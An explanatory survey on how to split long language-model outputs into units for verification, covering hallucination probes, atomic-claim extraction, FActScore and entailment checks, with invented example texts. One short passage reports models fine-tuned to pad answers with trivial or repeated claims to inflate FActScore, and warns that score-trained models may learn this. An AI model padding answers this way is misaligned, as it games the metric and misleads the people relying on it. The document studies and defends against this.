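# Choosing the unit of verification for long model outputs

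## What a unit of verification is

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write long answers, mathematical proofs and research reports that can run to forty pages. Some of what they write is wrong, and a person or another model, called the *verifier*, has to find the errors. A *unit of verification* is a piece of the output that gets its own verdict from the verifier. It can be a token (a word or part of a word, the smallest piece of text a model handles), a sentence, a claim, a step in an argument, or the whole document.

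The choice of unit hardly matters for short answers. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Canberra", a single verdict covers the word, the claim and the document. In a long text, the verdicts on these can differ. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way of scoring model-written biographies because long passages mix true and false information, which a single yes-or-no verdict describes poorly.

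In a *holistic check*, a verifier reads a whole response, such as a forty-page report, and returns one verdict. If the verdict is "wrong", the reader still doesn't know which page to distrust. The verifier may also return "right" because it missed an isolated error, which the correct text around it tends to hide. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives this hiding effect as the reason for splitting a response up. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) goes further and calls it infeasible to fact-check a long response in one go.

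Checking claim by claim shows where the errors are, but it can be slow and expensive. A research report may contain hundreds of claims, and according to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a single one can take hours to verify. Even for everyday questions, such as whether ambulances in Japan are free, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, 2026) spent about $7.50 on each claim their annotators labelled. At that rate, a report with a thousand claims would cost $7,500 to check. With automatic verifiers, the number of model calls and web searches grows with the number of claims, and related claims repeatedly trigger overlapping searches (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, *EAVer*, 2026).

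Small units also lose context. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. When the sentence is split, one of the pieces is "He was a director", which doesn't show who "he" is.

For a human verifier, the trade-off is partly about effort. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, contrast the easy task of comparing two entries in a conference schedule with verifying a long proof in a single pass, which may exceed the reviewer's attention, knowledge or time. But the easy check covers little. If a schedule has to meet 200 requirements and breaks one of them, a reviewer who tests one requirement at random has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the error. More checks raise the odds, but each one also adds a chance that the reviewer will mistakenly reject a correct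 schedule.

The choice of unit affects *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that let weaker judges supervise work they could not reliably check unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers more generally to less capable systems overseeing more capable ones. Both descriptions concern difficulty, whereas Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think that volume is likely to overwhelm human overseers long before AI output exceeds expert understanding. Smaller units can reduce the difficulty, but they increase the volume because each extra unit adds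 to the *decision load*, the number of verdicts a verifier must return in one call or sitting.

### An invented example

Here is an invented summary of an invented drug trial:

> The trial tested tarvolin, a drug for high blood pressure, in 480 patients. Its leader, Dr Maria Keller, trained as a cardiologist in Basel and founded a children's clinic in Graz. After six months, patients on the drug had lower blood pressure than patients on a placebo. The investigators then halved the dose.

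It has four faults:

- The trial had 420 patients. One token is wrong.
- There are two doctors called Maria Keller. One trained in Basel and led the trial, and the other founded the clinic in Graz. Each claim in the biography is true of one of them.
- The investigators halved the dose in the second month, before they had any results. A reader of the summary will credit the full dose with an effect that patients mostly got on half of it.
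- Three patients on the drug died, and the summary leaves this out.

### Four things that "unit" can mean

Writers on this subject use "unit", "level" and "granularity" for at least four things:

- what receives a verdict
- what text the verifier sees
- what evidence the verifier consults
- what the check reports at the end

Strictly speaking, only the piece that receives a verdict is the unit of verification. The other three can change without changing the unit. If a verifier judges the claim "The trial had 480 patients," that claim is the unit, even if the verifier reads the whole summary, looks the number up in a trial registry, and counts the verdict toward a percentage.

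A verifier can judge a small piece of text while reading much more, and the two are easily confused. Huang and colleagues call their verifier for research reports "document-level", which describes what it reads, but it gives its verdicts on single sentences. It reads the whole report to work out what a sentence means, then searches the wider literature, including work that the report never cites. If any part of the sentence fails, the whole sentence gets the bad label. The difference between what is judged and what is read is even larger in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), where the detector assigns every token a score from 0 to 1 but computes those scores from the full prompt and the full response.

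A verifier can also be given more text than it has to judge. Wanner and colleagues give their verifier a short claim, a fuller version of the same claim and a source document, and instruct it to verify only the short claim. They include the fuller version to identify the person or event that the short claim refers to.

The verdict on a claim can depend on which evidence it is checked against. The instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, call for separate verdicts on whether the source cited for a claim supports it and whether all the available evidence does. If the tarvolin summary had given the correct patient count but linked to a page that never mentions it, the claim would be true and the citation bad. The verdict can also depend on how much of the source is checked at once. In *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection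 in RAG* (2026), a judge first compares each claim with short, overlapping passages of the source text. The claim is then checked against the full text, because its support may be spread across several passages, none of which is enough alone.

The final result is usually coarser than the unit, either a percentage or one label for the whole answer, but it can also be finer. Niwa and colleagues had annotators judge claims, with access to the full response and up to ten web pages. When the annotators found a claim false, they also marked the words that made it false.

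### The usual pipeline

Most automatic checking of long factual text follows the same route. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, break it into four stages.

**Decompose.** A model splits the text into *atomic claims*, short statements meant to carry one piece of information that a verifier can check alone. The tarvolin summary might yield eight:

1. The trial tested tarvolin.
2. Tarvolin is a drug for high blood pressure.
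3. The trial had 480 patients.
4. Maria Keller led the trial.
5. Maria Keller trained as a cardiologist in Basel.
6. Maria Keller founded a children's clinic in Graz.
7. After six months, patients on tarvolin had lower blood pressure than patients on a placebo.
8. The investigators halved the dose.

Many systems add *decontextualization* here, which means rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning outside the original text. For example, a system might replace "its leader" with the leader's name.

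**Retrieve.** A search module takes each claim cᵢ and returns a set of evidence snippets Eᵢ, in the notation of *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026). The module may search the open web or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. Hu and colleagues use the top three Wikipedia articles for one of their datasets and the top ten Google results for the others.

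**Verify.** The verifier receives cᵢ and Eᵢ and returns a label yᵢ, "supported" or "not supported". Some verifiers return a score between 0 and 1 instead. Engineers usually treat this step as an entailment problem, checking whether the claim follows if the evidence is taken as given. In this standard form, the verifier gets only one claim and the snippets that the search found for it, not the original text.

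An *aggregation rule* turns the list of verdicts into one result. It may report the percentage of claims that are supported, or it may reject the whole text if a single claim is unsupported. Hu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the claim scores, which low scores pull down sharply, and call the text supported if the result is above 0.5.

Some versions have more steps. Wang and colleagues distinguish eight, including deciding which statements to check (opinions are excluded) and, after the verdicts, correcting the false claims and putting the response back together.

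### Precision, recall and false alarms

The commonest score to come out of this pipeline is *factual precision*, the share of stated claims that are true. In practice "true" means that a chosen source supports the claim. Min and colleagues made that dependence part of their definition, on the grounds that sources can conflict and that users should decide which they trust. Its counterpart is *factual recall*, the share of required facts that the text states. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, define the two side by side:

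factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the output

factual recall = required facts that the output covers ÷ all required facts

Precision and recall have different denominators. Precision is calculated from what the model wrote, while recall also requires a separate list of what it should have written. Jafari and colleagues draw this list from documents that a search returns for the question.

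The tarvolin summary scores much higher on precision than on recall. Seven of its eight claims find support, if a page about either Maria Keller counts, so its factual precision is 87.5%. Suppose the required facts are the drug, the correct number of patients, the effect on blood pressure, the month of the dose change and the three deaths. The summary covers two of the five, so its recall is 40%. A bad summary can therefore have high precision, and a model can even raise its precision by writing less, as Min and colleagues acknowledged when they left recall for later work. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) treats the possible consequences of omitting key information as being as serious as those of getting facts wrong.

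Verifiers also make mistakes. A *false alarm* is a correct unit or output that the verifier marks as wrong. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) monitors AI agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. It defines the false alarm rate as the probability of flagging a run that would have succeeded. Letting a failed run through is a *missed detection*. Zheng and colleagues measure missed detections for claims as the share of unsupported claims that the verifier labels "supported".

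Such rates apply only to the unit they were measured on. If a verifier wrongly flags one claim in a report of 300 correct ones, its false alarm rate on claims is a third of one percent. Under a strict aggregation rule, which rejects a report if any claim in it is flagged, that one error causes the whole report to be wrongly rejected.

### Which unit shows which error

A verifier can find the wrong patient count with almost any unit, provided it has the trial registry. A token verdict marks "480" itself, and a claim verdict isolates the count. With a sentence verdict, the reader still has to work out whether the drug, the disease or the number is wrong. A holistic check can also catch the error, but one number is easy to miss in forty pages.

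The error that merges two doctors named Maria Keller is harder to catch. It is a *combination error*, a false or misleading message that arises from units that are each true. A search for the clinic in Graz finds the Maria Keller who founded it, so the verifier reasonably marks the claim as supported. The error shows only when the unit includes both halves of the biography. Here a sentence is enough, if the verifier checks whether one woman did both things. If the biography ran over several paragraphs, the unit would need to be a group of claims about the same name, or the whole document. Another option is to carefully rewrite the claim so that it specifies which Maria Keller is meant. "Maria Keller, who led the tarvolin trial, founded a children's clinic in Graz" is a single claim, and it is false.

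The error in the dose change is in the word "then", which the decomposition above dropped, so claim 8 came out true. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) treats steps in the wrong order as an error even when each step is correct, and adds a separate check for the sequence. Another option is to make the order its own claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which deals with records of AI agents' actions, requires exactly two distinct events as evidence for any claim about order. A verifier that judges "The investigators halved the dose after the six-month results" against both dates will find the error. A verifier that judges the last sentence with the previous one in view might also find it, as might a token detector that reads the full text and marks "then".

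The summary doesn't mention the three deaths, so checking its individual tokens, sentences or claims cannot reveal them. This is an *omission error*. A holistic check can find it if the verifier has the trial record, or at least knows that a summary of a drug trial should account for deaths and looks for them. Otherwise, the units have to come from outside the summary. Chen and colleagues list what a complete answer should contain and turn the list into pass-or-fail checks, so "reports the three deaths" becomes a unit with its own verdict. Such a verdict is hard to support with evidence because there is no passage to point to. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* gives missing actions their own evidence type, which can rest on a marker that the action is absent from the record.

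## Checking tokens, spans and sentences

Text is already divided into tokens and sentences, so a verifier can check these units without rewriting anything. Splitting a text into claims usually takes an extra model call, and the claims no longer match the original text word for word. A *span* is between a token and a sentence in size. It is a run of neighbouring tokens, such as a name, a date or a phrase.

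### What a verdict on a token means

A token is rarely true or false by itself. In the tarvolin summary, "480" is wrong only because the sentence gives it as the number of patients. The same token could be right in a sentence about the dose in milligrams. Marking a token as wrong therefore means that it belongs to a stretch of text that is wrong.

To create training data for detectors, annotators mark the spans that are *hallucinations*, meaning text that the model invented or that the available evidence doesn't support. Each token then takes its label from its span. The detector in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a contest for finding such spans, learns two labels, one for tokens inside a hallucination and one for tokens outside.

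These inherited labels are crude. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, give the example "born in 2002", where perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong. "Born" and "in" are also labeled bad, although they would appear in the corrected text. To allow for this, they start training with a label on every token and gradually shift to a looser rule, which requires a high score on at least one token in a bad span and low scores on all tokens in a good span.

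### How detectors score tokens

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave each token as it wrote. *Perplexity* turns these probabilities into one number for a passage of n tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | everything before it) )

High perplexity means that the model assigned low probability to its own words, which is weak evidence about whether they are true. Bouke (2026) points out in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* that an unsupported sentence can be as fluent as a supported one. Perplexity also can't show whether a token was likely because of the source document or because of the model's training.

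A second signal comes from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for each token. Researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from them whether the token belongs to a hallucination. In its simplest form the probe computes

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the list of activations at token i, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute hᵢ anyway, so the verdict costs almost nothing and is ready as soon as the token appears.

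Other detectors are separate models that read the source and the finished answer and label the answer's tokens. Their raw output can be patchy. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the retrieved documents influenced each token, then smooths the scores because hallucinations tend to run over several tokens in a row. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) avoids single tokens by first splitting the answer into verbs and the phrases that go with them. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) merges neighbouring flagged tokens into highlights for the user, and can flag the whole answer if it contains any highlight.

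### Finding invented names in long answers

Obeso and colleagues built a probe that scores *entities*, such as names, dates and citations, in answers of several paragraphs. They asked Llama and other open models thousands of factual questions, requesting as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled each one as supported or not. The researchers trained a linear probe on these labels, and a stronger version that also adds a few trainable weights (LoRA adapters) to the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

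The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen invented entity scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The semantic entropy baseline samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

| Method | AUC | Invented entities found at a 10% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
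| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

The baselines score much higher on short answers. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, next-token uncertainty gave an AUC of 0.94 on trivia questions and 0.74 on long answers. Probes trained only on short answers also stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, so success on trivia is a poor guide to performance on long reports.

Even the best probe produces many false alarms. Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, ten of them invented. At the setting in the table, the probe would flag about seven of the invented entities and nine of the 90 real ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. The labels are also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. In Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling model found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

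A more basic limit is that many false statements, such as the one that merges the two Maria Kellers, connect real entities wrongly. Obeso and colleagues call these errors relational and acknowledge that there is no single bad entity to detect. Their labelling model sometimes marked a whole phrase instead, which catches some of these errors but makes the unit of verification less clear.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) uses one probe to find where each entity begins and ends, and another to judge the entity as a whole. When the second probe flags an entity, the model must maintain, retract or correct what it wrote, and further probes grade its retractions and corrections as a training reward. With this system running, Gemma-3-12B produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer initial errors, 35 from inserting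 the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, and 13 from the corrections fixing the flagged errors. Most of the reduction therefore depends on keeping the span detector running.

### Where a span begins and ends

Spans are harder to score than tokens or sentences because two people can agree on an error and still mark different words. *SOPO* (2026) uses a common solution and counts the characters that the detector's spans share with the annotator's. If the annotator marks "480" and the detector marks "480 patients", the detector has marked twelve characters, including all three wrong ones. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 25%, so its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.40, even though a reader would say it had found the error.

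Token accuracy can make a detector look better than it is when hallucinations are rare. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), every detector labelled 95% to 96% of tokens correctly, but the best F1 score for spans was 0.35. Only 4% of the tokens were in hallucinations, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been 96% accurate.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven detectors on 6,461 human-labelled examples from six tasks, including summaries, biographies and translations. The best F1 score for spans was 0.518, from a model fine-tuned on one of the benchmark's datasets. That model scored 0.835 on summaries from its own dataset but only 0.323 and 0.357 on summaries from two others. GPT-5-mini, which was given only a prompt and time to reason, was steadier across tasks, scoring 0.498 on spans and 0.691 on sentences.

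Some of that difference comes from span boundaries, which matter less when any overlap makes the whole sentence count as bad. GPT-5-mini's spans overlapped 75% of those that humans had marked, but the ones that were too long had an average of 23 extra words. When GPT-5.4 reviewed the spans that GPT-5-mini missed entirely, it attributed 64% to mistakes by the human annotators. Nobody checked that figure by hand, but if it is even roughly right, the scores understate how well the detectors work.

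### Sentences and entailment

A sentence usually makes a statement, so a verifier can check it for entailment just as it would a claim. The entailment model takes the source as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither.

Early attempts to check summaries this way used the entire document as the premise and the entire summary as the hypothesis. They did little better than guessing. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) traced the failure to a mismatch in length, since the models had been trained on pairs of single sentences. In their example, nothing in the document supports the last sentence of a three-sentence summary, yet the model gave the whole summary a 0.91 probability of following from the document.

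To fix this, they compared every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. For each summary sentence they kept the highest entailment score, reasoning that one supporting sentence is enough. In the example, these scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the unsupported sentence stood out. The summary's score was their average, 0.67. A trained variant, which uses the whole spread of scores instead of only the highest, reached 74.4% balanced accuracy on six datasets, five points above the best earlier method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on good summaries and on bad ones, so guessing gets 50%.

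Laban and colleagues also varied the size of the pieces. The table shows balanced accuracy under the simple rule (highest score, then average) for two versions of the entailment model, one trained with extra data.

| Document | Summary | Standard training | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Two-sentence blocks | Whole | 64.0% | 69.7% |
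| Two-sentence blocks | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |

For the model with standard training, splitting only the summary gained one point, and splitting both the summary and the document gained almost 15. The better-trained model hardly benefited from splitting and did best when it judged single summary sentences against the whole document. Much of the original case for small pieces therefore came from a weakness of the verifier. Splitting the document also creates a problem when a summary sentence combines facts from two distant places, because no single passage supports the whole sentence.

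Bouke's detector keeps the sentence as the unit but doesn't need a trained verifier. It uses a language model to compute how likely each sentence of an answer is with the source in view and again without it:

gap = average over the sentence's tokens of [ log p(token | source) − log p(token | no source) ]

Removing the source usually makes a sentence that depends on it less likely under the scoring model, but hardly changes the likelihood of an unsupported sentence. A small drop therefore suggests that the sentence is unsupported. Scoring each sentence separately ranked unsupported sentences better than one score for the whole answer on all three benchmarks, by 0.033 to 0.071 AUC. The method is weakest on short factual questions, where the scoring model may predict the answer without the source.

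Sentences are imperfect units of verification because they can mix true and false content and can contain words such as "its" that refer to something outside the sentence. Showing the verifier the preceding text resolves those references but doesn't separate the true content from the false.

### Sentences compared with claims

Claims, which the next section covers, are meant to separate the true parts of a response from the false ones. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether claims work better than sentences when a detector has no source and must rely on the model's own consistency. The paper follows the usual pipeline without retrieval, in three stages that split the response into sentences or claims, give each unit a confidence score, and combine the scores.

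Most of the methods start by sampling ten more answers to the same prompt. The simplest then uses an entailment model to estimate how strongly each new answer implies the unit, and averages the estimates. Made-up details should vary between answers and so score low, but an error repeated in every answer will go undetected.

The researchers ran five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two datasets, one with 500 requests for biographies and one with 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each unit against the relevant Wikipedia article. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, the best method for claims beat the best method for sentences by 0.05 to 0.12 AUC. The best scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 for claims and from 0.57 to 0.72 for sentences.

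One likely reason is that sentences mix correct and incorrect claims. In GPT-4o-mini's biographies, 65% of the claims were correct, but only 35% of the sentences were fully correct. Sentences averaged about four and a half claims, so only about 14% would have been fully correct if errors fell at random. The actual share was higher because errors cluster in the same sentences. Some of this clustering is an artefact of overlap between the extracted claims. For example, "was a pilot for Apollo 11" and "was a pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969" count as separate claims.

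The grading may also exaggerate the gap. When GPT-4o regraded a sample, it agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences, so the labels for the sentence detectors were noisier. The answers averaged 80 to 156 words, much shorter than a research report.

Sentences did better than claims in seven of the ten combinations with one family of methods, which turns each unit into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. For example, the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" works poorly because it leads to the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", which has several correct answers. The full sentence lists all her professions, and a question about the list has one answer.

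A comparison like this also depends on whether the extracted claims represent the original text fairly. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. One claim misstated the response, and 13 were accurate but needed context to make sense. Extraction also missed three claims. It was therefore not a major source of error here, at least for short encyclopaedic answers.

### Where the cheap units suffice

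Tokens and short spans suit live highlighting, where a person sees the warning and can look the detail up. Checking claims is slower. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a system often has to wait for a complete sentence before it can extract a claim. Names, dates and figures suit small units because an error in one sits in a few tokens. But matching names against the source is not enough. A baseline in *SummaC* that flagged summaries for naming people, places or organisations absent from the document reached only 56.8% balanced accuracy.

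Sentences are often enough for summaries of a known source, since a flagged sentence is short enough to reread. Checking sentences also takes less computation than checking claims. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, the simplest method needed about 50 comparisons per answer for sentences and 250 for claims. Bouke's detector can use about one forty-seventh as much computation as a language model that judges every sentence, though the language model is more accurate.

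Scores that take little compute can also help judge a whole answer. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate model read the source, question and answer, and trained a probe on its activations to give each response one score. On 2,700 answers, the probe reached an AUC of 0.894 and a token detector reached 0.864. Averaging their scores for every answer raised the AUC to 0.924, and this worked better than sending only the uncertain answers to the probe.

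Letting such a detector act on its own is riskier. When Obeso and colleagues made a model abstain as soon as any token scored above a threshold, it hallucinated meaningfully less but also lost about half of its correct answers.

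## Atomic claims and how they are extracted

A language model usually writes the atomic claims, and its choices affect every verdict that follows.

### From summaries to FActScore

The idea of atomic claims comes from research on summaries. In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau proposed *summarization content units*, short pieces of content that evaluators could look for in different summaries of the same material. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, cites this work and three later papers as the basis for the atomic fact.

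Min and colleagues used atomic claims to check biographies written by language models. They had found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Annotators can label such a sentence "partly supported", but may disagree about what that means. If they count it as a failure instead, an answer that is mostly right can score as badly as one that is mostly wrong.

FActScore avoids both problems by measuring factual precision as the share of extracted atomic facts that a knowledge source supports. A model's FActScore is this share averaged over the prompts it answers. Excluding refusals presumably helped ChatGPT, which declined about 14% of the requests.

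The score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they satisfy these assumptions reasonably well. In 2023, human annotators scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, at 71.5%.

A model extracts the facts from one sentence at a time, given the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts". The prompt also contains eight worked examples, seven fixed and one chosen because it resembles the sentence. For the human evaluation, annotators revised the model's list before anyone checked it.

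The examples in a prompt seem to matter more than the instruction. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) compared FActScore's prompt with one instructing the model to split each sentence "as much as possible". With the same examples, the prompts produced almost the same number of claims per biography, 32.6 and 32.9. When the researchers split the examples more finely by hand, the number rose to 43.5.

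### Where splitting should stop

An atomic claim is supposed to carry one piece of information, but it's hard to say what counts as one piece. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, point out that researchers seldom define the term rigorously. Their example is "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could stay whole or be split into three claims, about the medal, the event and the date.

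Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that splitting has no natural endpoint. Their example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", divides easily into one claim for each state. But an extractor could also produce vaguer claims, such as that some state has banned plastic bags or that California has banned something, and even "California exists". They leave atomicity out of their criteria for a good extraction for this reason, and because the evidence that finer claims help verifiers is mixed.

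Several stopping rules exist, and they give different results for the plastic bags example. One reply is that any rule will do if everyone uses the same one.

Wanner and colleagues base their definition of an atomic claim on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and a related theory of how sentences describe events. An atomic claim gives a property of one thing or a relation between two. Existence doesn't count as a property, so the definition excludes "California exists", but it still requires separate claims for two states mentioned in the same sentence. In practice, extractors don't split sentences this finely. Given a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death, none of the methods they tested split the date into day, month and year, or produced a separate claim that he had died.

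*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a grammatical rule instead. A claim breaks the rule if it joins two clauses that each have a subject and verb, or if it contains certain kinds of subordinate clause. The rule allows two nouns joined by "and", so the original sentence about California and New York is already atomic.

*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) uses a language model to decide when a claim is atomic. The model keeps splitting each claim until it returns only one. Three of 183 Wikipedia summaries still had claims left to split after ten rounds, and Huang discarded them.

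### How the number of claims changes the score

Suppose a biography of an invented chemist, Clara Voss, makes four claims:

- She was a French chemist.
- She studied in Lyon and Paris.
- She won medals in 1921 and 1925.
- She died in Rome in 1950.

The biography says Voss died in Rome in 1950. She died there in 1951, but everything else is right. Three of the four claims are true, so the biography scores 75%. A finer extractor splits each claim in two. "She died in Rome" is now counted as true, and only "She died in 1950" is false. Seven of the eight claims are then true, and the same biography scores 87.5%.

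More generally, suppose k of n claims are false and an extractor cuts every claim into m pieces. If each false claim yields only one false piece,

score = 1 − k ÷ (m × n)

and the score approaches 100% as the pieces get smaller. But if Voss were still alive, both halves of the last claim would be false and the score would stay at 75%. It can also fall. An extractor that lists "She died in 1950" and "She died in Rome in 1950" as separate claims counts the same error twice. Wanner and colleagues saw this kind of overlap in the output of FActScore's own prompt.

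They also measured how much the extractor matters on real text, using 6,000 biographies by 12 language models. The table shows the averages.

| Extraction method | Claims per biography | Claims that the original sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
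| "As much as possible" prompt | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| Grammatical parser, with a model to tidy its output | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Prompt with hand-split examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

The three prompts from earlier research produce between 20.2 and 32.9 claims on average, and the hand-split examples extend the range to 43.5. The methods that produce the fewest and the most claims still give the same average score, 33.0%. One plausible reason is that these biographies contain many errors, and a claim that is wrong throughout splits into several wrong claims. The danger in the Voss example is greatest when a text is mostly right and its errors are small.

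Averages also hide differences between models. GPT-4 scores between 51.1% and 56.1% with the prompts in the table, but only 35.6% with the grammatical parser, slightly below the much weaker Alpaca 65B at 36.5%. The parser sometimes invents claims, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", from a sentence about someone who had earned both degrees. These claims count against the biography even though the parser introduced the error.

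Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. They prefer the extractor that produces the most supported claims per text. Huang objects that an extractor could get the highest count by repeatedly paraphrasing the same claim.

### Trivial and repeated claims

FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so a model can raise its score by adding true but trivial claims. "Biden is a human" counts as much as the date of a law he signed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating that sentence ten times.

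One experiment tested how much obvious or repeated statements affect scores. Two small models, Mistral-7B and the much older GPT-2, were fine-tuned to write biographies full of such statements. The biographies were then scored with and without Core, a filter that removes these claims before verification.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
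| Mistral, obvious statements | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitions | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious statements | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitions | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 contains very little information about most people, but it can still generate obvious claims, such as that someone is a person. Repetition helped it less than these claims did, probably because it must first generate a true fact to repeat.

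The filter first gives each claim a weight for how informative it is. Someone writes, or a language model generates, a list H of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" and "X exists". Another model then estimates how likely the claim c is given each of them:

weight(c) = the smallest value of −log p(c | h), for h in H

If "X breathes" has a probability of 0.99, its weight is about 0.01. A claim with a probability of 0.001, perhaps that X won a particular medal, has a weight of about 6.9. The filter then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. Paraphrases imply each other, so the filter keeps only one. Given "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission", it keeps the second.

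In another test, Jiang and colleagues planted errors in normal biographies and padded them with obvious or repeated sentences. With enough padding, these biographies scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore, but they never did when the filter was applied.

The filter also lowers the scores of ordinary text. On medical questions, with a different base score, the score for normal answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues judged the filter by whether it resists padding and had no human scores to compare against, so it isn't clear which medical figure is closer to the truth. The choice of H also matters, since a statement obvious in a biography may be informative elsewhere.

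Padding is a particular concern when developers use the score as a training target, as some have with FActScore, because a model may learn to pad its answers without anyone asking it to.

### Which sentences are checkable

Some sentences contain nothing that evidence could confirm or refute. Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported and found that five were subjective. One was a prediction that an actor's achievements would "surely prove to be as heroic" as those of his characters. Extracting claims from such sentences lowers the score for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

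VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in 2024, builds a filter into the extraction prompt. For each sentence, the model returns either a list of claims or "No verifiable claim". Metropolitansky and Larson compared VeriScore with their own method, Claimify, and with SAFE and DnD, which have no instructions for sentences without factual claims. They used 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, and annotators had judged that 63% of the sentences in them contained something checkable.

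| Method | Checkable sentences that yielded claims | Uncheckable sentences skipped |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 99.6% | 2.7% |

VeriScore almost never extracts a claim from an uncheckable sentence, but it skips about a third of the checkable ones, and errors in those sentences don't lower the score. SAFE and DnD extract claims from nearly every sentence, checkable or not, which leaves much more to check. When Metropolitansky and Larson tested whether the claims were faithful to the answers, they had 7,420 from VeriScore and 27,717 from DnD.

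Claimify first uses a model to check whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and, if only part of it is verifiable, to rewrite it without the rest. It also drops sentences whose meaning readers would probably disagree on, even if parts are clear. This removes 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model.

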